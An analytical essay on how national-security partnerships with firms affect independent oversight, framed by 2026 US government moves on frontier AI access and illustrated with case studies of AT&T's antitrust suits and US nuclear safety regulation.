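# Security crises, technology firms and the state: what past partnerships show about AI oversight

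## How a regulated firm becomes a partner of the security state

Governments rely on private companies in wars and security crises because the companies own telephone cables, payment records, aircraft factories and vaccine plants that the state needs at short notice. Most of these companies also answer to regulators. Courts police how they use customers' data, antitrust authorities monitor their size, and safety agencies license or test their products. One part of the government therefore wants a company's help while another is supposed to restrain it, and in a crisis the department that wants help has the more urgent case.

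AI companies reached this position in 2026. In early June the White House issued an executive order that gives the US government a "voluntary" first look at new AI models that meet a classified threshold. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its latest models, and the company suspended access for all customers. Anthropic, a frontier AI lab (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models), was already in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts these events and argues that decisions about access to such models are moving from open politics to a few security officials. If that is right, the next questions are whether treating AI labs as national-security assets weakens the regulation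 of their safety, and which institutions kept their independence when other industries went through something similar.

### Partners and overseers

A *state partner* is a private firm that continually supplies a security agency with data, access or technology, whether by agreement or under compulsion. Answering one subpoena does not make a firm a partner, but the distinction is less clear when a firm answers thousands. Facebook received 32,716 requests from US law enforcement in the first half of 2017 and produced at least some information for about eighty per cent of them, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. A firm that handles so many requests needs permanent staff and agreed procedures, even if it complies case by case.

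*Independent oversight* is scrutiny by a body that neither the firm nor the agency using its services controls, and that can get information and act on it. A body can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, an independent judge may never hear of a secret programme, while the agency's own lawyers may know every detail of it but report to the agency's director.

Crises also damage different kinds of oversight in different ways. Courts, inspectors general and legislative committees protect legality and privacy by asking whether the agency had a right to the data and whether the firm had a right to hand them over. Secrecy is the main danger to this work, since people can't challenge a transfer they don't know about.

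Antitrust authorities police market power, where secrecy matters much less because anyone can see that a firm is large. But the security agency may prefer the firm to be large. *Cooperation or Resistance?* surveys scholars, some of whom point out that surveillance is more convenient for a government when a few companies carry most communications.

Safety regulators license and test products, and a crisis leaves them less time to do so. But a security agency that will use a product has some reason to want it to work, and no comparable reason to protect the privacy of the people it is watching. Safety oversight might therefore survive pressures that privacy oversight would not. It might also shrink to the hazards that worry the security agency.

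### The bargain

The process starts with a need that a firm can meet faster than the state can. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US investigators found that the hijackers had used ordinary banks, airlines, telephone companies and flight schools, and that those businesses held the useful records. Jon Michaels, a law professor at UCLA, describes what followed in "Deputizing Homeland Security" (*Texas Law Review* symposium *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*, 2010). He counts as "deputies" only the state partners that help voluntarily, which excludes firms that act under a government contract or a legal order.

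Voluntary help from a firm is legally valuable to US agencies because it can spare them from seeking a court order. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they share with a business. *Tech Giants at the Crossroads* (Michaels, 2018) explains that an agency would need a court order to force customer data out of an unwilling company but can take the same data from a willing one without legal process. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2018 but did not abolish it.

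To get this help the state can ask, pay, order or threaten. A request may simply appeal to patriotism. Soon after the attacks, for example, the CIA told executives of Western Union, the money-transfer company, that the country was fighting for its survival. A contract is subject to procurement rules, which normally require the government to choose on price and quality. An order, such as a subpoena or a regulatory directive, leaves a document that the firm can contest. The state seldom has to make a threat explicit. Michaels notes that technology firms are afraid to refuse a government that both regulates their industry and buys a great deal from it, so a polite request may carry much of the force of an order without leaving a document the firm can contest. Hurel makes the same observation about the "voluntary" preview of AI models, which came within days of a directive showing what the government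 could order.

The benefits a firm receives for cooperating vary. FedEx, the courier company, refused requests from law enforcement before 2001 but afterwards agreed to open and inspect packages at the government's request. It became the first private company with a seat on the FBI's regional terrorism task force, received threat information earlier than other businesses, and obtained an exceptional licence to run its own police force with powers of arrest. Its rival UPS declined to help unless legally compelled and, as far as the public record shows, received none of these benefits. Michaels wrote in a 2010 article that FedEx's perks "might be viewed as compensation", but he does not document an explicit deal.

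Legal protection is easier to document. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 shields companies from civil liability for weaknesses in their infrastructure if they first disclose those weaknesses to the government. Congress can also grant *retroactive immunity*, which ends liability for acts already committed, as it did in 2008 for companies that had helped with the wiretapping begun in 2001. The executive can invoke the *state secrets privilege* to keep evidence out of court, and sometimes to end a case, on the ground that disclosure would harm national security. Favours from regulators are the hardest benefit to trace, because a regulator that decides not to act rarely records why.

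The two sides then grow used to working together. Michaels's best example began as an ordinary contract for telephone companies to process national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval. The companies' employees worked in FBI offices and had FBI email accounts. They told agents that "exigent letters", which were meant for emergencies, were quicker and required less evidence, and they generated the letters for the FBI to sign. Eventually they let agents take "sneak peeks" at records before making any formal request. One employee kept an email folder named "TEAM USA". The Justice Department's inspector general described all this in a 2010 report. Until then neither side had much reason to invite outside scrutiny, because the companies risked liability and the FBI would have lost a quicker way to get records.

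The argument so far concerns privacy law. A security agency that depends on a firm in this way might plausibly also oppose antitrust suits or safety rules aimed at that firm. Michaels's examples don't establish this, though it is the question that matters most for AI.

### Accomplices or checks

Michaels had set out the pessimistic view in "All the President's Spies" (2008), an article on intelligence partnerships in the war on terror. By his later summary, these partnerships inhibit meaningful oversight by Congress and the courts. When cooperation rests on an informal understanding, a judge has no order to review. Secrecy rules stop the firm from complaining, and a firm that could complain might look unpatriotic. He describes two "scripts" for dealing with business, an official one of authorised inducements and commands and an unofficial one that intelligence officers improvise. If he is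 right, oversight will fail worst where cooperation is informal and recover when the parties return to formal legal process. In *Tech Giants at the Crossroads*, he therefore proposes that firms should cooperate when, and only when, the government has met some nontrivial legal requirement, and should then obey the same privacy laws that bind the government. He thinks firms might welcome such a rule because they would no longer have to guess what their competitors had agreed to.

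Alan Rozenshtein, also a law professor, argues nearly the opposite in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). Surveillance intermediaries are companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which dominate digital communications and data storage and whose cooperation surveillance relies on. He argues that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and that they do so by insisting on procedure and suing instead of cooperating voluntarily, by designing products that make surveillance harder, for instance with encryption, and by rallying legislators and the public. Lawsuits and lobbying let judges and Congress decide questions that an agency had been settling alone. Technology firms were also among those who pushed the president to supervise intelligence collection more closely, according to Rascoff's *Presidential Intelligence* (2016). On this theory, large firms with many customers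 to lose should be the ones that resist, and their resistance should strengthen oversight.

Rozenshtein argues that a company overrides a decision made by elected bodies when it redesigns a product to make itself unable to comply with a lawful warrant. He also warns that the market gives firms no precise incentive to bring surveillance into line with what voters want, so he does not treat them as guardians of the public.

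The Harvard chapter finds both accounts true of some firms some of the time. Its examples give little reason to rely on corporate resistance, because the firms checked the government where doing so suited them. In 2006 Google refused a government subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. Google's refusal came days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to improve its reputation on privacy. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland and won on appeal, though Congress overrode the ruling by statute in 2018. Microsoft could easily obey the rule it was asking for because it kept customers' data in centres near where they lived. Google and Facebook, whose data moved around the world, would have struggled to comply.

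Publicity seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Cooperation or Resistance?* describes a wave of company lawsuits that came after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, when foreign customers were leaving American providers. A firm can earn little credit for resisting a request that must stay secret. But Yahoo fought secret demands years before the leaks, so fear of losing customers cannot be the whole explanation.

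### Whether crisis powers recede

Michaels and Rozenshtein write about how partnerships operate, while an older dispute concerns what remains after an emergency ends. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet, expanding in each crisis and afterwards retreating only part of the way. Lawyers apply the idea to constitutional limits. Bradley (2013) describes the worry that a government may use an emergency to opportunistically expand its power and leave precedents that distort the law in normal times.

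The main reply comes from Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*. They object that the ratchet theory "lacks a mechanism": it does not explain what lets power rise and then stops it from falling, or why rational people would keep consenting to the arrangement. They argue that the long growth of executive power owes more to technological and demographic change than to a string of emergencies, and that individual rights have grown over time too. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, also credit emergencies with some of the best American reforms, including the end of slavery, social security and the administrative state. The last example means that many regulators themselves began as responses to a crisis. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain power in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give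 them.

This is a strong reply to the claim of a general law of history, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about firms. A partnership may contain the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule could not find: equipment already installed, staff already cleared, a supplier with revenue to protect and an agency with no substitute for that supplier. They also defend judicial deference partly on the ground that people pay closer attention to public affairs in an emergency, which limits political trickery, but people cannot pay attention to a programme they have never heard of.

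The predictions differ enough to test. If Higgs is right, oversight lost in a crisis should return only partly, even long after the danger has passed. Posner and Vermeule would expect oversight to recover, or the crisis to produce a better watchdog than the one it displaced.

### The language of security

*Securitisation* theory covers an earlier stage, when people decide what sort of problem they face. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how someone with standing declares that a thing people value faces an existential threat. If the relevant audience accepts this, measures that would break the ordinary rules become acceptable. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. A *security framing* presents a question mainly as one of national security, so that security agencies take the lead and the response relies on exceptional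 powers.

Hurel's RUSI commentary finds the pattern in AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body with a mandate that leans towards national security. The commentary does not object to governments inspecting models. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand access, but under rules published in the statute, while the American preview depends on criteria that outsiders cannot see. *Regulatory capture* normally means that a regulator comes to serve the firms, or the government customer, that it should be checking. Hurel warns of a different kind of capture, in which labs with no shared standard each negotiate alone and the government can shape what they offer one company at a time.

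Securitisation theory predicts that oversight can shrink even when regulators' legal powers stay the same, because the important decisions are made elsewhere. Oversight should return when someone gets the matter treated as an ordinary political question again.

### Five questions for each case

The theories can be tested against any partnership by asking the same things of it.

1. **What did the state want?** Data, a product and plain obedience threaten different kinds of oversight.
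2. **By what lever did it get this?** Michaels expects an informal request to do more harm than a formal order.
3. **What did the firm get?** Payment for a service is ordinary commerce; immunity or a dropped lawsuit comes at an overseer's expense.
4. **What happened to the overseer?** It may have lost its powers, its information or its nerve, or have kept all of them.
5. **What, if anything, restored oversight?** Rozenshtein would look to the firm's own resistance, Michaels to a return to legal process, and Higgs would expect the repair to be incomplete.

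## AT&T and the antitrust suits of 1949 and 1974

The Justice Department tried twice to break up AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, and the Defense Department objected both times. The first suit, filed in 1949, ended in a settlement that left the company intact. The second, filed in 1974, ended with AT&T giving up its local telephone companies. AT&T also helped the government with surveillance, but these suits concerned its market power. They are therefore evidence on whether a security agency will protect a large supplier from antitrust law, and on what can stop it from succeeding.

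### Letters from the Defense Department

AT&T owned the local companies that served most American telephone customers, the long-distance lines between them, and Western Electric, which manufactured their equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Laboratories, the group's research arm. On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued in federal court in New Jersey, alleging that the group had monopolised the telephone equipment business. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and license its patents to anyone who asked.

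By the early 1950s AT&T was also an arms supplier. It managed Sandia, a laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons, and built missiles, including the Army's anti-aircraft Nike. It would soon win a large contract for SAGE, a computerised air-defence network. *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, an online chapter from History of Computer Communications whose title should say Western Electric, says AT&T had become indispensable to the Defense Department.

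In 1959, the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee reported on how AT&T had used that position in the first suit. Greene (1983), the federal judge who presided over the second suit, relied on the subcommittee's findings in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* when he reviewed the settlement. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the prosecution suspended. On the same day, AT&T's counsel told the attorney general that the suit was distracting key executives from defence projects. Lovett asked for a postponement in March, though nobody in his department had independently checked whether a trial would slow the war effort. The attorney general refused, but AT&T still got a delay, since the court file shows no activity between the autumn of 1951 and April 1953.

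AT&T tried again when the Eisenhower administration took office. Its general counsel, T.B. Price, met the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in June 1953. According to Price, Brownell wanted a way to end the case and thought AT&T could easily name a few practices to give up without much harm. Price wrote this account eight months later and had reason to remember Brownell as encouraging, but the eventual settlement closely resembled what he described.

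In July the new defence secretary, Charles Wilson, sent Brownell a letter urging him to end the suit without separating Western Electric from AT&T. Wilson warned that separation would break up an organisation on which critical defence projects depended. The Defense Department had earlier asked AT&T to explain why the military should care about the case, and the company had supplied a memorandum that looked like the department's own work. The letter Wilson signed was nearly identical to that memorandum.

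The telephone regulator also put up little resistance. In 1955 the Justice Department asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its views, and AT&T promptly contacted each commissioner. The commission replied that it did not consider the separation of Western Electric essential. According to History of Computer Communications, a staff lawyer, Bernard Strassburg, had drafted two paragraphs that were more candid, but the commissioners left them out of the reply. In one he acknowledged that the commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and in the other that the commission's powers depended on its resources.

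### What the 1956 decree left and what it changed

The two sides settled by consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties negotiate. The New Jersey judge approved it on 24 January 1956 after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey recorded in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that he had heard no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law. His one substantive question was about the know-how that patent licensees would receive. The government's answer contradicted AT&T's reading of the decree, and AT&T's counsel did not correct it.

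AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. In return, it had to stay in the regulated business of carrying communications, which shut it out of the young computer industry. Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, or for the government, so it could continue its defence work. AT&T also had to license its existing patents without royalties and its later ones at reasonable rates. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that companies seeking the royalty-free licences had to offer AT&T licences on their own patents for a reasonable fee.

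The patent terms of the 1956 decree led to more invention. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared how much later invention built on Bell's patents and on exactly matched patents from other owners. After the decree, follow-on invention rose for the Bell patents relative to the matched patents and stayed higher. In the working-paper version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated the increase at 17 per cent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

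The published study found the gain only outside telecommunications, the industry the Justice Department had sued over. This would make sense if free patents were of little use to equipment makers, whose main potential customers still belonged to AT&T and bought from Western Electric.

The 1956 decree also doesn't explain the spread of every Bell invention in those years. AT&T began licensing the transistor in 1952, four years before the decree, and held symposia to teach other companies how to use it. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger's *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* found that use of the technology increased dramatically afterwards. When the licensing began, however, AT&T was already a defendant in a suit that demanded patent licensing.

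### Did defence pressure decide the first suit?

The House subcommittee blamed Brownell, accusing him of partiality towards the defendants. The Justice Department refused to hand over its files, so the subcommittee had to reconstruct the negotiations from the papers of AT&T, Western Electric, the FCC and the Defense Department. The Defense Department gave AT&T the same documents, including correspondence between cabinet members, one day after the company asked for them.

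This shows that AT&T and the Defense Department worked together, but it is weaker evidence that their pressure caused the result. Lovett's letter had failed during a war, when a defence argument should have been most persuasive. Brownell had also told Price that he wanted to be rid of the case about two weeks before Wilson's letter arrived in 1953, which counts against that letter having been decisive.

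The change of administration explains more. Stanley Barnes, who took over the Antitrust Division in 1953, inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as he could, according to History of Computer Communications. In private meetings that year, the Justice Department indicated that it might give up on separating Western Electric from AT&T in return for a face-saving concession. The department settled with IBM at about the same time as with AT&T, also for patent licences and changes in business practice. The IBM settlement suggests that the department was ready to accept such terms from large firms generally, though the comparison is imperfect because IBM did defence work too.

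Defence pressure did have some influence on the settlement. *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (Greene, 1981), a ruling on evidence in the second suit, described the 1956 decree as based at least partly on defence considerations. AT&T had been lobbying defence officials throughout the first half of 1953, so Brownell may well have known their position before he met Price. Most plausibly, the new administration wanted to settle anyway and the Defense Department gave it a respectable reason to drop its main demand. Without that reason, Brownell might have held out for more, but he would probably still have settled.

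### Weinberger and Baxter

The Justice Department concluded that the 1956 decree had not been enough. In November 1974 it filed a new suit in Washington, alleging that AT&T monopolised telephone services as well as equipment. The case moved slowly until 1978, when Judge Greene ordered both sides to set out their contentions in increasing detail, which left 82 episodes in dispute. The trial opened in January 1981, as the Reagan administration took office.

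George Bolling, an Army colonel who managed defence communications, followed the Pentagon's response closely in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983), a book for the National Defense University. It reproduces a letter of 21 February 1981 from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to the attorney general. Weinberger wrote that control of the country's strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network, and he opposed any divestiture that would disrupt it. He then told a Senate committee that he had urged the Justice Department to dismiss the suit. On 8 April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, put that request in writing.

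Carlucci's letter went to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who had just become head of the Antitrust Division. Baxter was in charge of the case because both of his superiors had withdrawn over past connections with AT&T. He promised to take the military's concerns into account in any divestiture, but told reporters that he intended "to litigate it to the eyeballs". History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* explains that he wanted to separate local telephone service, which needed regulation, from the businesses that competition could discipline. This theory of the case did not depend on punishing AT&T.

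The Pentagon then produced a study, dated 30 June 1981, predicting that divestiture would have a "lethal long-term effect" on the network's usefulness in emergencies. AT&T offered the study in evidence. The judge held a hearing in August to find out who had written it, and learned that the Defense Communications Agency had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical content. The only official who claimed the expertise to check that material was a lawyer. Only AT&T had been invited to comment on the draft, and it received the finished study about a week before the Justice Department did.

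Greene admitted the study as evidence because the Pentagon had held these opinions for decades and would have expressed them without AT&T's help, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent assessment. He found no fault with AT&T for answering a request, but he criticised the defence officials, who had in effect cooperated directly with the government's opponent in a lawsuit. The episode closely resembles the Wilson letter of 1953, but AT&T's authorship of that letter stayed hidden until after the case was over. In 1981 Greene questioned the officials responsible and discounted their evidence less than two months later.

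### The settlement and its review

In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case after the government had presented its evidence. By December AT&T faced an uncertain verdict and bills in Congress that might have imposed harsher terms than Baxter would. On 8 January 1982 the two sides announced that AT&T would divest its 22 local operating companies. AT&T kept Bell Laboratories, the long-distance network and Western Electric, which the Justice Department had tried to separate from it in the 1949 suit. The settlement also freed AT&T from the 1956 limits on the businesses it could enter. Weinberger had wanted to keep the network together, but the settlement split it up.

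Hoping to avoid a long review, the parties filed their agreement in New Jersey as a modification of the 1956 decree, and a judge there approved it three days later. He then granted their request to transfer the case to Greene, who set the approval aside and called the parties' reasoning "disingenuous". Greene applied the Tunney Act, a 1974 law under which outsiders can comment on an antitrust settlement and a judge must then decide whether it is in the public interest. More than 600 comments arrived, totaling over 8,500 pages. One came from the Defense Department, which still preferred an undivided AT&T.

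That preference did not persuade Greene. Trial witnesses, many with close ties to the Pentagon, had testified that defence agencies increasingly relied on their own communications systems and on suppliers other than AT&T. Without appearing to gamble with national security, a judge could now reject the argument that only one company could do the job. Nobody had tested the equivalent argument in 1953.

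Greene accepted that the Pentagon had practical needs. The settlement required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, but did not specify who would pay for this office, what resources it would have or whether it could give the companies orders. Greene told AT&T to resolve these points in its reorganisation plan. He also insisted that the court approve that plan and be able to enforce the decree on its own initiative. One of his reasons was the history of cooperation between AT&T and the two departments since the 1950s, which he said did not inspire confidence that they had been protecting the public. The parties accepted his changes, the decree became final on 24 August 1982, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

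The month after the decree, President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of up to thirty industry representatives who advise the president on keeping communications working in a crisis. Planning that had taken place inside AT&T now required many companies to cooperate, and the committee gave them a forum for doing so. It mattered because it let the government keep working closely with telephone companies without preserving a monopoly for that purpose. Even Bolling, who thought that divestiture had weakened the national network, expected competition to offer the military good opportunities if the military adapted. The committee is not an overseer, since its members come from the industry, and it was created too late to explain why Baxter held firm in 1981.

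### Why the second suit survived

The government could drop an antitrust case even during the trial. On the day of the AT&T settlement, Baxter dropped the government's separate suit against IBM, which had been at trial since 1975. If he had agreed with Weinberger, he could have tried to drop the AT&T case too, and Greene could not have prosecuted it in his place. Baxter's refusal was therefore probably essential to keeping the case alive. It also owed a good deal to luck, because his superiors happened to have conflicts of interest and he happened to arrive with firm views about regulated monopolies. The president could still have overruled or dismissed him.

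The court's role depended less on personalities. Greene could check the Pentagon's claims against the trial record, and the Tunney Act gave him a reason to examine the settlement, whereas the New Jersey judge had no such reason in 1956. Justice Department officials had told Congress that the act was unnecessary because their internal procedures already protected the public. They made the same argument to Greene about enforcing the decree, and he answered that Congress had chosen to rely on institutions rather than on the good faith of particular officials.

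This history gives some support to Posner and Vermeule, who expect oversight to recover after an emergency, since later oversight of AT&T was stronger than earlier oversight. But AT&T remained intact for thirty years after the Korean War ended in 1953, and recovery required a second lawsuit, a new statute and an official willing to refuse the defense secretary.

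## Nuclear energy: separating the promoter from the safety regulator

In the AT&T suits, the Defense Department had to lobby a separate agency, the Justice Department, on its supplier's behalf. Nuclear energy began without that separation. For twenty years a single agency made the country's atomic weapons, promoted civilian reactors and decided whether those reactors were safe. In 1974 Congress gave civilian safety to a separate regulator but left the weapons plants to regulate themselves. In 1988 it created an advisory board to oversee the plants. Both the regulator and the board came under heavy pressure in 2025 and 2026.

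### One agency with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly of atomic technology and created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. The act put weapons and secrecy first and allowed no private commercial use. Congress let private companies own reactors in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, mainly because of the Cold War. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report that forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but that officials feared losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. The 1954 act left the AEC with three jobs: continuing the weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

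The commissioners cared about safety, if only because a bad accident could have ruined the industry. But they felt more pressure to show progress. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept threatening to make the AEC build power plants itself if private firms were slow. Nobody had much experience with power reactors, so safety was largely a matter of judgement. The commissioners found it easier to assume that engineers would solve a safety problem later than that a utility would build a reactor.

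A 1956 case showed the consequences. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that they had too little information to be confident it could run there without danger to the public. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve a conditional permit. One of the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily approve a permit before the safety requirements had been met, but said that waiting might delay a very important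 programme.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, won some reforms by attaching them to a bill that the AEC badly wanted. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, which was more than any other industry could get but too little for a catastrophe. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Anderson picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Victims gained a fund that a bankrupt utility could not have provided, but for anything above the cap they would depend on Congress. (Telephone companies and vaccine makers later received liability shields of their own.)

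The act also made the advisory committee a statutory body, opened its reports on licence applications to the public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them to get the insurance. Legal protection for firms usually weakens oversight, but here Anderson used it to strengthen oversight.

### The emergency cooling dispute

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors four or five times as large as any that engineers had run. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

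Larger reactors also undermined engineers' assumption that the containment building around a reactor would hold in the radioactivity if the core melted. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the core can melt if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a molten core might breach the containment building. Public safety then depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which was meant to flood the core with water before it melted.

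The AEC had little experimental evidence that these systems would work. It had been planning a test reactor since the early 1960s, but weak management and a lack of money delayed the project. The AEC also moved funds from this and other safety research to the breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, one-sixteenth the length of a real one. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure stopped the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break.

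The tests cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to predict an accident, but they did not prove that existing systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in design as well as size. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the Joint Committee. It had promotional reasons, since utilities were demanding faster licences and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971 the commissioners issued interim standards for emergency cooling before their own task force had finished studying the problem.

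News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, attacked the standards as vague, and scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC agreed to hold public hearings, hoping to settle the dispute once instead of in every licensing case.

The hearings, which began in January 1972, had little independence. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the critics, pointed out that the AEC staffed the hearing board with its own employees. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards insisted in a letter to the AEC's chairman that month, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should receive the committee's advice only in written consensus reports. That would have hidden any disagreement among its members.

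Walker and Wellock write that testimony at the hearings nevertheless revealed divisions among the AEC's own experts about the value of the interim standards. Sixty citizens' groups took part, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, alongside the regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of utilities. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards. Since the hearing board belonged to the AEC, most of the credit for these results probably goes to the public record and to opponents who understood the engineering.

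### The 1974 split and the weapons plants

The AEC was also losing support elsewhere. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that its environmental procedures made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, declined to appeal and told industry executives not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles. Many environmentalists welcomed the change, but the cooling hearings soon damaged the agency's credibility again.

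President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and a development agency that took over the laboratories and the weapons programme. Both opened on 19 January 1975, and the development agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Congressional staff had considered such a split eighteen years before the Act, in 1956, when the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear energy was already obvious. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people.

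The act did not give the NRC authority over the weapons plants, most of which private contractors ran for the government. The development agency, and later the Energy Department, set both the safety rules and the production targets for these plants. The law still describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of defence nuclear facilities, as Sosson (2026) notes in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an Energy Department presentation.

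The results included serious fires at Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, in 1957 and 1969. In the mid-1980s people living near the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio learned that it had released uranium dust and contaminated wells. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by critics of current policy, describes Hanford, which made plutonium in Washington state, as the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere. The briefing blames the harm to workers and neighbours on a Cold War decision to shield the plants from outside oversight to maximise production. The AEC had combined the same roles in its civilian work, but the weapons plants faced far fewer public hearings, lawsuits and hostile experts until the 1980s.

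### A board that can look but not order

In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to give the energy secretary independent advice. It has seats for five civilian experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party, according to the DNFSB.

The Board has a right to enter secret sites, question staff and read documents. When it finds a serious problem, it can send the secretary a formal recommendation, which it publishes without any classified details. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation in public. He must produce a plan for carrying out any recommendation he accepts, and if he rejects one and the Board reaffirms it, he must explain his final decision to Congress. The Board cannot shut a plant, fine a contractor or order a repair, so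 its influence depends on what it can find out and on how reluctant the secretary is to refuse in public.

A dispute over the Savannah River Site in South Carolina shows the limits of the Board's power. In 2019 the Board recommended safety improvements at the site's plant for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Energy Department rejected the recommendation. The Board could not overrule it, but in 2023 it demanded yearly reports on the department's progress in protecting workers from large tritium doses after an accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake. The Board told Congress in a letter of 10 July 2026 that the department had missed that year's report (DNFSB, 2026).

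By the Board's own account, the department cooperated fully with it for most of three decades. The first serious breach came in May 2018, when the department issued an order that sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, Defense Daily reported. At a hearing that August, Board staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including documents on safety problems at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. Department officials denied any change in their approach to safety, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

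Congress sided with the Board, and in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 it strengthened the department's duty to provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary. In 2021 it ordered the two agencies to write down how access would work, and they signed an agreement the following year. The Board must also tell Congress twice a year about any requests the secretary denied.

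The 2020 act also weakened the Board by stopping members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expired, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Since then a president has been able to empty the Board by nominating nobody. The Board lost its quorum of three in January 2025. When the acting chairman's term ended that October, Patricia Lee was the only member left, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. Exchange Monitor noted that senior staff could still demand reports from the department under powers the acting chairman had delegated to them. But unlike a formal recommendation, a staff demand does not require the department to give a public yes or no.

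The department then began to withhold information. In January 2026 the Board had reported delays but no formal denials (DNFSB, 2026). By July it had counted eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the worst in its history. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons programme, had removed Board staff from a regular safety call with its sites and stopped sending them weekly reports from the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. It also refused to release the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart warheads. The Board had to suspend a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current, because officials were deciding whether the Board had jurisdiction over the testers.

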